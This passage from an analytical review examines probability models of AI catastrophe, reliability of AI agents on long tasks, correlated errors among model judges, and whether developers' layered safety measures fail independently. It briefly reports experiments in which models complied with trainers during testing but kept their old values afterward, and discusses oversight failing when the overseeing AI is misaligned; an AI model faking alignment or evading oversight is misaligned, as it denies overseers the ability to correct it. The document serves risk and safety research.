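These products are correct, but the discussion around them contains three slips, which appear in both the preprint and the published version. In one, Cappelen and colleagues write that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. That factor compares the pessimist's 65.61 per cent chance of destruction with the optimist's 0.01 per cent. Their chances of survival, 34.39 and 99.99 per cent, differ by a factor of about 2.9.

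Another forecaster gives each layer a 5 to 25 per cent chance of success, for a stated risk of 24 to 81 per cent. The upper figure is right, but the lower one should be 0.75⁴, or about 32 per cent. A risk of 24 per cent would require each layer to have a 30 per cent chance of success.

The table's caption also gives the product of the chances of success where it should give the product of the chances of failure. Following it literally would swap the results of the strong optimist and the pessimist. None of these slips affects the five results, but the first makes the disagreement about survival look far larger than it is.

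### Keeping the risk below 5 per cent

Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist unreasonable, given the challenges to every layer, and conclude that the risk is significant, perhaps at least 5 per cent. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80 per cent chance of saving humanity, extremely powerful AI arrives with a probability of at least 20 per cent. To keep the total risk below 5 per cent, alignment and oversight together then need more than a 75 per cent chance of success, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. They infer that optimists must be quite confident in particular survival stories.

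Each layer needs less confidence than the combined figures suggest. If alignment and oversight each have an even chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 75 per cent. For the plateaus, about 55 per cent each gives a combined chance of 80 per cent. With four equal layers, a 53 per cent chance for each brings the risk below 5 per cent. Getting the risk below 1 per cent takes about 68 per cent each, and getting it below 0.1 per cent takes about 82 per cent.

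A forecaster who has little faith in most of the layers needs strong confidence in the rest to keep the estimated risk low. If three layers each have a 20 per cent chance of working, the fourth needs just over 90 per cent to keep the risk below 5 per cent. Each chance is also conditional on the earlier layers having failed, so even 53 per cent per layer is more demanding than it looks. The figure for oversight, for example, applies only to a world where powerful AI exists, no ban has held and the AI's goals are dangerous.

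The risk is proportional to each layer's failure probability, so one disputed number can change the result a good deal. Raising alignment's chance of success from 50 to 90 per cent would cut the alignment fan's estimate from 21.6 to 4.3 per cent. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, argues that the challenges to this layer are too weak to lower that chance much. Conflicting goals between countries don't necessarily lead to destruction. An AI might want power because it is useful for almost any goal, but this does not show that the AI would want so much power that it would destroy humanity to get it.

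Svarc also finds the evidence thin. One cited example of a model learning the wrong goal is a program that asks an unnecessary question before doing a sum. Many of the others are old and come from systems built quite differently from current ones.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter each other because their strength is comparable, which may not be true of people and a superintelligent AI. They also cite newer experiments in which models behaved as their trainers wanted during a test but kept to their old values when the test appeared to be over. These experiments are better evidence that alignment can fail in current systems, but they don't settle how likely a much more powerful system would be to destroy humanity, which is what the alignment figure has to express. Cappelen and colleagues stress that they never claimed to have proved alignment impossible, and that each consideration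 only needs to lower the probability of alignment somewhat.

### Oversight that depends on aligned AI

If AI becomes widespread, people will probably use it to oversee other AI. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, points out that this works only if the overseeing AI is itself aligned. If alignment fails, some methods of oversight therefore fail too.

His example is a forecaster who knows nothing about the layers, gives each an even chance and so arrives at 6.25 per cent. This forecaster also has no idea whether successful oversight would rely on aligned AI, and therefore gives half of its 50 per cent to methods that do and half to methods that don't. Once alignment has failed, only the second half is left. Oversight then has a 25 per cent chance of success, and the probability of destruction is

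0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.09375.

The change from 6.25 to 9.375 per cent is a 50 per cent rise in risk. Grossi describes it as a rise of roughly 33 per cent, which is the increase as a share of the new figure rather than the old one.

He then adds oversight methods that depend on the cultural plateau, since banning powerful AI is a crude way of controlling it. If the three kinds of oversight are equally likely, and the failures of alignment and the cultural plateau rule out two of them, oversight has only a one in six chance of working. The total risk is then about 10.4 per cent.

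The correction is needed only if the original 50 per cent ignored the failure of alignment. The model uses oversight's chance of success given that alignment has already failed, so a careful forecaster would not have counted methods that need aligned AI. Grossi accepts that the formula itself is right. His figures also depend on how he divides up the methods. If only one of ten equally likely kinds needed aligned AI, the risk would rise only to about 6.9 per cent.

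Still, his objection identifies an easy mistake, because people naturally consider each layer separately and then multiply the probabilities. In the island example, the second company might learn about the castaway from the first company's boat. The castaway would then be wrong to give the second company the same chance whether or not the first had sent a boat.

Cappelen and colleagues partly invite the mistake by calling the challenges to the four layers structurally independent. They later concede that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. Limits on how reliable safety mechanisms can be make both difficult, and an AI in conflict with people will also be harder to control.

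### One unknown behind several layers

A single unknown can affect several layers at once, as humanity's competence does in Soares's argument. The following calculation, which is not part of the published debate, assumes that all four layers have the same failure probability q and that they fail independently for any given q. The forecaster considers all values of q from 0 to 1 equally likely.

The average value of q is 1/2, so each layer considered alone has an even chance. Multiplying four halves gives 1/16, or 6.25 per cent. But the probability that all four fail is the average of q⁴, not the fourth power of the average:

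∫₀¹ q⁴ dq = 1/5.

The chain rule gives the same answer. The first layer fails with probability 1/2. Its failure is evidence that q is high, so the second layer fails with probability 2/3 if the first has failed. The third then fails with probability 3/4 and the fourth with probability 4/5, and

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 = 1/5.

The moderate optimist, who enters a 50 per cent chance of success for every layer, therefore assumes that three failures in a row are no evidence about the fourth layer. A forecaster who believed in a shared q would instead enter success chances of 50, 33, 25 and 20 per cent.

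With n layers of this kind, the probability that all fail is 1/(n + 1). For ten layers that is 1/11, compared with 1/1,024 if each failed independently with a known probability of one half. Bringing the risk below 5 per cent would take 20 layers, compared with five in the independent case. Eckhardt and Lee's formula for two programs has the same structure, with the unknown q in place of the difficulty of an input. For two layers, it gives the square of q's mean, 1/4, plus its variance, 1/12, which equals 1/3.

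One unknown shared by all four layers is an extreme case, because the scientific barriers to powerful AI have little to do with how well governments cooperate. In the next table, only some of the layers share the unknown q, and each of the others fails independently with probability 1/2.

| Layers that share the unknown | Probability that all four fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1/16, or 6.25% |
| Alignment and oversight | 1/12, or about 8.3% |
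| Cultural plateau, alignment and oversight | 1/8, or 12.5% |
| All four | 1/5, or 20% |

The third row might describe a forecaster who is unsure how competent governments and AI companies are, since their competence affects every layer except the scientific one. Treating the other three layers as equally uncertain and equally sensitive to competence is still a simplification.

The results also depend on how uncertain the forecaster is about q. Suppose all four layers share the same q, which averages one half. If q is equally likely to take any value between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability that all four layers fail is 6.8 per cent. If q is equally likely to be 0 or 1, that probability is 50 per cent.

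Dependence between the layers can also reduce the risk. If powerful AI arrives because research turns out to be easier than expected, research on controlling it may be easier too. Oversight would then be less likely to fail once the technical plateau had failed, and multiplying the layers' separate failure probabilities would overstate the risk.

### Attempts at one layer that affect another

Grossi raises a different problem, that a failed attempt to build one layer could weaken another. Suppose a serious accident leads to a partial ban and funding for AI research dries up, but a powerful AI still arrives, more slowly and mainly by improving itself. Because people had stopped studying such systems, their methods of control would be outdated and oversight would be less likely to work. The AI might also learn from old records that humanity had tried to prevent its existence, and conclude that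 people were a threat.

He compares this to nuclear power, where accidents made it harder to build new reactors. He suggests the loss of research and funding delayed safer designs and left countries relying on older plants.

Applied to the alignment fan's figures, this effect could cancel the benefit of trying for a ban. Suppose that a campaign doubles the chance of a lasting ban from 20 to 40 per cent. If the ban fails, however, the campaign will have reduced alignment's chance from 50 to 40 per cent and oversight's from 40 to 30 per cent. The risk of destruction becomes

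0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.227,

slightly more than the original 21.6 per cent. If the delay instead gave researchers time to raise alignment's chance to 60 per cent and left oversight unchanged, the risk would fall to about 13 per cent. These figures are invented, and Grossi offers no evidence on which effect would be stronger.

Successful oversight can also make a cultural plateau less likely. Hawthorne and his co-authors imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans more powerful systems. Ten years later, one of these gets past the old safety technology and destroys humanity.

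They recommend preparing to use any accidents to win support for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. Preventing an accident avoids the direct harm, and the accident may have had little chance of leading to a ban.

Conditional probabilities can represent these effects, but forecasters must specify the conditions. "The cultural plateau fails" includes worlds where people campaigned for a ban and lost, and worlds where nobody tried. A forecaster can average over both, but someone deciding whether to campaign needs a separate estimate for each. Hawthorne and his co-authors similarly note that decisions may require the probability of destruction under a particular safety strategy.

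### Upper and lower bounds

The product equals the risk only if the four layers are the only ways to survive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss several awkward cases, such as rescue by aliens, repeated good luck, people merging with AI, and hostile AIs that keep each other in check. They fit some of these into alignment or oversight and suggest that a forecaster could add a category for other survival stories.

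Grossi doubts that anyone could assign a probability to this extra category. Giving it an even chance halves the moderate optimist's risk to 3.125 per cent. If the category contained four separate stories, each with an even chance, the risk would be 0.5⁸, or 0.39 per cent. Since nobody knows how many stories are missing, he concludes that there is no sensible basis for a single number or even a range.

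His example is a good argument against giving every item on a list an even chance. Merging the two plateaus into one layer with an even chance would instead double the risk to 12.5 per cent, although the world would be the same. But the original product is still useful as an upper bound if the four conditional probabilities are right, because adding ways to survive can only lower the risk.

The philosopher Leonard Dung interprets it this way in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*. His main example of an omitted story is a world with many superhuman AIs, some or all of them misaligned, in which no single AI can take over because the others would stop it. Humans are in a similar position, since no one person has the power to destroy humanity and large groups struggle to coordinate.

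Dung argues that calling this a kind of oversight doesn't solve the problem, because the number for oversight accounts for it only if the forecaster thought of it when choosing that number. Adding a category for everything else doesn't help either, since nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of.

Arguments that start from catastrophe, such as Carlsmith's, give a lower bound because they may leave out some routes to it. Dung recommends using both methods and placing the risk between the two results. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. This check resembles the one Soares proposed to Carlsmith, but it doesn't require either list to be complete.

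The check works only if both estimates cover the same outcome and period. Carlsmith's 5 per cent is for permanent disempowerment by 2070, and that outcome might include cases where AIs rule but leave people free in their personal lives. Cappelen and colleagues exclude such cases, so Carlsmith's figure is not necessarily a lower bound on theirs.

Both bounds also hold only if the probabilities in them are right. If the moderate optimist gives oversight a 50 per cent chance of success but the correct figure is 25 per cent, as in Grossi's example, the supposed upper bound of 6.25 per cent is below the correct product of 9.375 per cent. Omitting survival stories makes the estimate too high, and overlooking dependence between the layers usually makes it too low. These errors could cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to.

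In their December 2025 responses to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their model gives an upper bound and are willing to add a fifth story for worlds with many AIs. But they doubt that the model overestimates the risk by much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. Someone who has considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter has covered most of the likely reasons for staying away, even if the list is incomplete.

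The comparison supports them less than they suggest. People have seen guests miss many parties and know the usual reasons, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI. Adding the fifth story to the calculation is simple, but its probability is hard to estimate. If it had a 30 per cent chance of succeeding once the other four had failed, the alignment fan's risk would fall from 21.6 to 15.1 per cent.

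Cappelen and colleagues also consider whether many AIs would be safer than one. In their simple model, if some of the AIs are aligned and all of them bargain peacefully, the aligned AIs get resources roughly in proportion to their number, and humanity survives. With a single AI, survival depends entirely on whether it is aligned. But the AIs might fight, or the misaligned ones might find it easy to kill people despite the others. Aligned AIs might also be weaker because making them safe reduces their abilities.

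These assumptions determine whether the AIs are in parallel or in series in a block diagram. If one aligned AI is enough to protect humanity, they are in parallel, and ten independent AIs, each aligned with probability 0.5, give a survival probability of 99.9 per cent. If one misaligned AI is enough to destroy humanity, they are in series, and the same ten AIs give a survival probability of 0.1 per cent. The number of AIs therefore doesn't indicate safety unless we also know whether they can defend people against each other.

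### Harm that accumulates

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks to question whether a successful layer ends the danger. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt catastrophe, such as a nuclear war. An accumulative risk grows as AI spreads through the economy, politics and the military and makes them more fragile, until some shock causes them to collapse.

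Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis, which can happen without any single bank causing it. Banks can keep reducing their cash reserves for years without obvious trouble, because each can borrow from the others when it runs short. Once reserves are low enough, an ordinary shock can spread through the whole system. Similarly, widespread use of AI could do growing damage even if AI stopped improving, so a technical plateau might not be enough for survival.

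Accumulating harm could also weaken the cultural plateau. Cappelen and his co-authors expect a ban to follow an accident, but a system that absorbs every shock until it reaches a tipping point may have no accident before then. Vredenburgh therefore suggests monitoring how fragile important systems have become, much as central banks now test whether banks could withstand a sudden shock.

Vredenburgh doubts that governments would impose a ban purely as a precaution. She argues that a rule against choices that risk very serious harm may never apply, because each new AI system adds only a little risk. Cappelen and his co-authors reply that each year of development also makes later development more likely, so decision-makers should count those later risks too, and the total will eventually cross whatever limit the rule sets. This answers the objection in principle, but Vredenburgh's point was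 that the limit is vague and that politicians can choose to consider one decision at a time.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that if fairly weak AI caused human extinction over hundreds of years, the technical plateau would by definition not have held, because the AI would have been powerful enough to threaten humanity. The formula can therefore include accumulating harm without change.

The definition of a technical plateau is stricter than AI merely failing to become superintelligent, so the plateau should be less likely. Suppose a forecaster confuses the two, and that AI which never becomes superintelligent would still slowly destroy humanity in 5 per cent of cases. The moderate optimist's risk would rise from 6.25 to 8.75 per cent. The strong optimist's would rise from 0.01 to about 4.5 per cent, because this forecaster gives the technical plateau a 90 per cent probability.

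Vredenburgh would also count a future in which people survive for a long time with very low wellbeing, perhaps because AIs have taken most of the resources. Cappelen and his co-authors left this out of their definition but consider it unlikely to add much. They argue that if competition for resources led AIs to reduce people to subsistence, it would probably also lead them to cause extinction.

They acknowledge another omission, which remains however the technical plateau is defined. The United States and China might fight a nuclear war because of their race to develop AI, before either had built an extremely powerful system. Such a war would bypass all four layers, so even if the layers' failure probabilities were right, their product would not be an upper bound on the probability of every catastrophe that AI development could cause.

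## AI models as parts in long tasks and in votes, 2025 and 2026

Researchers can count how often existing AI models fail, though nobody has data on how often civilisations survive powerful AI. If any single mistake would spoil a long task, its steps are in series. A panel of models that decides by majority vote is a k-out-of-n system.

### A half-life for AI agents

METR, a research organisation, tests AI agents, which are models that can carry out computer tasks by themselves. It measures or estimates how long skilled people need for each task, and fits a curve to each agent's success rate against that time. An agent's 50 per cent horizon is the human working time at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that this horizon had been doubling about every seven months.

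Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the way success falls with length. Suppose that an agent has the same probability of failing in every minute of human working time. As with a vacuum tube that has a constant failure rate, its probability of success then falls exponentially:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50 per cent horizon. An agent with an even chance of finishing a day's work has a one in four chance of finishing two days' work. It makes no difference whether an hour-long task counts as one step or sixty, because the probabilities for successive stretches of time multiply.

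The model also predicts how much shorter a task has to be for the agent to succeed more often. The longest task that it completes with probability p has length

h × ln p / ln 0.5.

For p = 0.8 this length is 0.322h, or about a third of the 50 per cent horizon. For 90 per cent success it is about a seventh of the horizon, and for 99 per cent about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability divides the length by about ten. If horizons double every seven months, an agent that completes day-long tasks 99 per cent of the time arrives about four years after one that completes them half the time.

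METR's published horizons allow a direct test of the half-life model. The last column of the table shows the 80 per cent horizon that the model predicts from the 50 per cent horizon.

| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Predicted 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 19 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | 0.19 or less | at least 5 h 09 min |

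Ord had data on only the first of these agents, and its ratio was within the margin of error. The half-life model fits the other two badly. On tasks of 27 minutes, it predicts that Claude Opus 4.5 will fail 6 per cent of the time, but METR's curve gives a failure rate of 20 per cent. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from METR's original set of 170 tasks and those for Mythos Preview from a larger, later one, so the two ratios don't show a trend. But both agents' 80 per cent horizons are shorter than the model predicts, as were those of the older agents, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons.

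People don't fit the constant-rate model either. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20 per cent of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord gives the model's prediction for 12 hours as 6.25 per cent, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the correct prediction is 0.4 per cent and the gap between people and the model is much larger than he stated.

### Falling failure rates or unequal tasks

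A low ratio means that agents fail surprisingly often on short tasks, given how well they do on long ones. One possible reason is that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this explanation in February 2026 and gave up the constant rate. He was persuaded by a reanalysis of METR's data with the Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ),

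where s sets the scale and κ the shape. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant. If κ is below 1, the rate falls with time, as it does for equipment whose manufacturing defects show up early. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

The change matters most far from the 50 per cent horizon. On a task ten times as long as that horizon, an agent with a constant failure rate succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time, and a Weibull agent with κ = 0.6 succeeds 6 per cent of the time. On tasks shorter than the horizon, the Weibull agent does worse than the constant-rate agent, and its 80 per cent horizon is only 0.15 times its 50 per cent horizon.

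A κ of about 0.48 would produce Claude Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09. Ord had expected a value closer to the human one, but the estimate was similar to those for other agents. This puzzled him, and he suspected that the data for any single agent were too noisy. He also warned that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99 per cent horizon twenty times as long. Nobody can yet tell from these data how long a task an agent can do with 99 per cent reliability.

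The failure rate might not fall within a task. Ord pointed out in a footnote to his first paper that some tasks may be harder per minute than others. Suppose that, at every task length, an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and a hundred hours on the rest. Its average success rate falls to 80 per cent on 44-minute tasks and 50 per cent on 4.9-hour tasks, a ratio of 0.15. The failure rate is constant within each task, but it seems to fall when the tasks are averaged because the agent fails the hard ones early and most of its later successes are on easy ones.

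METR's curve can arise from averaging over tasks that each have a constant failure rate, if the rate differs between tasks. The curve sets the odds of success on a task of length t at (h/t)^β, where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β controls how steeply success falls. When β is 1, the probability of success is h/(h + t), which reaches 80 per cent at t = h/4. Averaging exp(−λt) over tasks whose failure rates λ follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h gives the same formula. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao 2026) shows that some mixture of constant rates produces the curve whenever the 80 per cent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon.

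Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview both meet this condition. Their ratios therefore rule out a single half-life for all tasks but are compatible with a constant failure rate within each task. Zhao proves that the same curves could even come from failure rates that rise during a task, if tasks differ enough.

Running each task twice can help show whether an agent's failure rate falls during a task. If the failure rate is a constant λ, two independent runs of a task of length t both succeed with probability exp(−λt)² = exp(−λ × 2t), which is also the probability of one success on a task twice as long. The two probabilities remain equal after averaging over tasks, provided that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. If the failure rate falls during a task, two successes should be as likely as one success on a task more than twice as long.

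Zhao found no agent for which METR's data clearly showed this. For the typical leading agent, succeeding at two tasks of the same length was as likely as succeeding at one task only 1.3 to 1.4 times that length. Taken at face value, this means agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on, perhaps because their mistakes accumulate. But the result is weaker in the newer data. When Zhao used only tasks whose human completion times came from actual attempts, none of the ten leading agents clearly had a rising failure rate.

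Another, simpler explanation of the pattern is that human working time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for an AI. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian, who analysed cases where METR ran the same agent on the same task several times. In 83 per cent of these cases the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the runs were independent. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to cut the same task off at several lengths, but METR's data contain each task at only one length.

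The series picture is still useful, because long tasks give an agent more chances to fail. But the data don't support estimating the risk of failure on any given task by compounding the agent's average failure rate per minute over the task's length. Much of the risk depends on the particular task, and an agent that has failed a task will often fail it again on a second attempt.

### Voting at every step

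When a task consists of many similar steps, voting can make a very long series reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution nearly always failed beyond five or six disks.

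Meyerson and colleagues made a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, for each move. Each call included the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other.

The reliability of this rule is easy to work out if there is only one wrong answer. Let p be the probability that a vote is right. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image in which every vote is reversed and the wrong answer wins. The winner has exactly k more votes than the loser, so the first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This holds for every such pair, so

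odds that the right answer wins = (p/(1 − p))^k.

If one vote in ten is wrong, the odds of a correct result are 9 to 1 with a single vote and 729 to 1 with k = 3. The next table applies the formula to the whole puzzle, assuming that each vote independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong.

| Lead required, k | Probability of a wrong move at one step | Probability of solving the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
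| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Each extra vote in the required lead cuts the error rate at a step by a factor of about a thousand, so a task can be about a thousand times as long with the same chance of success. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s, and the total cost grows as s ln s. Even if one vote in ten were wrong, a lead of eight would be enough for a 95 per cent chance of solving the million-step puzzle.

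Giving each call several moves would cost much more, because the chance that a call gets them all right shrinks exponentially with their number, and the system would need many more calls to collect enough matching answers. Lyons and Vanderkulk's computers also gained from small modules, but their voting circuits could fail, which limited how small the modules should be. In this system, ordinary software counts the votes and practically never makes a mistake.

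The system solved the puzzle with k = 3 and no wrong moves, and most steps needed only the minimum of three votes. But the votes were not fully independent. If every step had been equally hard, the first two votes would both have been wrong by chance on one or two steps at most, and Meyerson and colleagues found more. They reduced the number of these steps by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or very long, because the reasoning behind such answers was often confused. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (word fragments) had an error rate of around 1 in 10, compared with around 1 in 1,000 for shorter ones.

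One step took 18 votes. In the published examples of wrong answers to that step, the model mistook the bottom disk on the same peg for the top one and chose the same illegal move. It wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so the system counted these as different answers and split the wrong votes.

A step like this is the main danger for the method. If the model were right only 40 per cent of the time on a single step and usually gave the same wrong answer, voting until one answer led by three would select that wrong answer with probability 0.77, and requiring a larger lead would raise the probability. One such step in a million can spoil the whole solution. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, so that a misreading caused by one wording doesn't recur.

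The puzzle also suits voting unusually well. The prompt contains a strategy that determines every move. Each step has exactly one right answer, and software can compare the model's answers character by character. The position fits into a few lines, and the steps stay about equally hard however many disks there are. Because the right answers are known in advance, the researchers could measure the model's error rate before choosing k.

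Few long projects have these properties. Someone planning a research programme has to decide what the steps are, and two good plans may have no sentence in common. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a strategy from finding one, and tested only the first at this scale. In a small follow-up, their system also had to break multiplication problems into parts by itself. With enough votes, it solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers. This is some evidence that the method extends beyond fixed procedures, but a multiplication problem has one right answer and a standard way to divide up the work.

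### Different models, same mistakes

Repeated votes from one model can't correct a mistake it makes consistently. Votes from several models might, if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* with answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions and the other 349 models and 12,032 questions.

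Researchers counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On one leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60 per cent of the time. On another, where most questions had ten options, the average pair agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

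This agreement weakens a vote. Suppose that two of three models are wrong on a question with four options. If they agree, which happens in 60 per cent of cases instead of 33, they outvote the third. If they disagree, there is no majority, and the user at least knows that something is wrong.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. Part of the agreement may arise because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also produce higher agreement among accurate models, because they would all choose the correct answer and be marked wrong.

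Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would have:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

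Suppose two models are each right on 90 per cent of questions with ten options. If they were independent, both would be right on 81 per cent and they would choose the same wrong answer on another 0.1 per cent, so they would agree on 81.1 per cent. If they actually agree on 88 per cent, their similarity is (0.88 − 0.811) / 0.189, or about 0.36. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not only its first choice.

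Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both question sets. Question difficulty probably explains little of this trend. Better models could look more similar if they failed only on the hardest questions and all models made similar mistakes there, but similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

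Both studies used models that were available by early 2025 and relied mainly on multiple-choice questions. They don't show whether newer models have continued to converge, or how similar their mistakes are in long tasks. Some evidence comes from programming, where the question goes back to Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that two 2026 studies repeated that experiment with AI coding agents and found that the agents' programs often failed together.

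Ghanem applies Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning to the case where one model checks another's work. If the same kinds of code are difficult for both models, more flaws get through than the product of their separate failure rates suggests. Suppose a model writes a flaw in 10 per cent of programs, and a checker misses 20 per cent of flaws planted by researchers. If the two models failed independently, 2 per cent of programs would contain a flaw that gets through. If the checker misses half of the flaws that the first model tends to write, the figure is 5 per cent. Testing the checker only on planted flaws would therefore make it look better than it is.

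### How many votes a panel is worth

Developers often use panels of language models to grade the answers of other models. Several studies in 2026 estimated how much such a panel gains from its size. If n judges have equally variable errors and every pair has correlation ρ, the average of their votes varies as much as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. As n grows, this effective number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. The beta factor sets the same kind of limit on redundant equipment.

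| Study | Panel | Average correlation | Effective votes | Limit for a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 judges | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judges | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 30 answers from different models | 0.59 | 1.65 | 1.7 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5 per cent of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. The judges shared a bias, since about half of these mistakes were false findings that one statement contradicted another. The limit of about two effective votes seems to hold for larger panels too. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes for 32 judges on three similar tasks.

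The effective number measures how much the average vote varies, not how often the majority is wrong. Suppose every judge errs on 10 per cent of items and the correlation between their errors is 0.44. These figures can arise if a fifth of the items are so hard that each judge has an even chance of getting them wrong, and no judge errs on the rest. A very large panel then also errs on 10 per cent of items, so voting gains nothing. The same figures can arise if all judges are wrong on 4.7 per cent of items and each errs independently on 5.6 per cent of the others. A very large panel then errs on only 4.7 per cent of items, less than half as often as a single judge.

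Panels can be useful even when their effective number of independent judges is low. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labels for products in online shops, a panel of 21 judges did better than any of its members. The panel consisted of different models and different prompts for the same model. Judges from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families, so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt.

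But models from different families don't always make different mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates by 15 small models, and finds no clear difference between pairs from the same family and pairs from different ones. Repeated answers from one model scattered independently around that model's average for the question, so averaging them removed the scatter but left the error in the average itself. The models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, and mistakes in the answer key explained only a small part of this.

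## Whether AI developers' safety measures fail independently, 2025 and 2026

To guard against dangerous behaviour, AI developers train a model to behave well, run classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous use) alongside it, and test it before release. If harm requires all these measures to fail, they are in parallel, and the risk depends on how often they fail together.

### What developers claim for layered protection

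Developers call this approach defence in depth, as nuclear engineers do. Dung and Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives several examples. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical safety proposes a range of techniques and invokes defence in depth when discussing people misusing AI. OpenAI's post *How we think about safety and alignment* lists it as a core principle.

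The argument for using several layers of safety measures is that no single layer is good enough. Dung and Mai quote the International AI Safety Report of 2025, an expert review, which found that no existing method could reliably stop models from producing even overtly unsafe output.

Having several layers is not evidence that they fail independently. Dung and Mai cite no joint failure probability from either company and knew of no earlier study devoted to which safety techniques share weaknesses. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer whose safety case relies on several layers needs evidence of how often they fail together as well as how reliable each one is.

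Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the techniques are independent, they all fail with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail 10 per cent of the time, and nine of the ten add no protection. If a tenth of each technique's failures come from causes that all ten share (a beta factor of 0.1), they all fail about 1 per cent of the time, a hundred million times the independent figure. To reduce the probability that all ten fail to one in a million, the beta factor would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

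### Seven techniques and their shared weaknesses

Dung and Mai examined seven techniques meant to make a model safe through its training or design. They left out monitoring, safety tests and governance, but consider them promising further layers because they work so differently.

| Technique | How it should make AI safe |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely |
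| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) | An AI rates the answers, following rules that people have written |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which learns to do better than its supervisor |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, on the assumption that the truth is easier to defend |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides a hard task among weaker AIs, and training builds their combined skill into a stronger one |
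| Representation engineering | Researchers find activity inside the model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or suppress it |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals |

They then listed seven failure modes, which are conditions that leave a technique with a non-negligible chance of failing.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
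|---|---|---|
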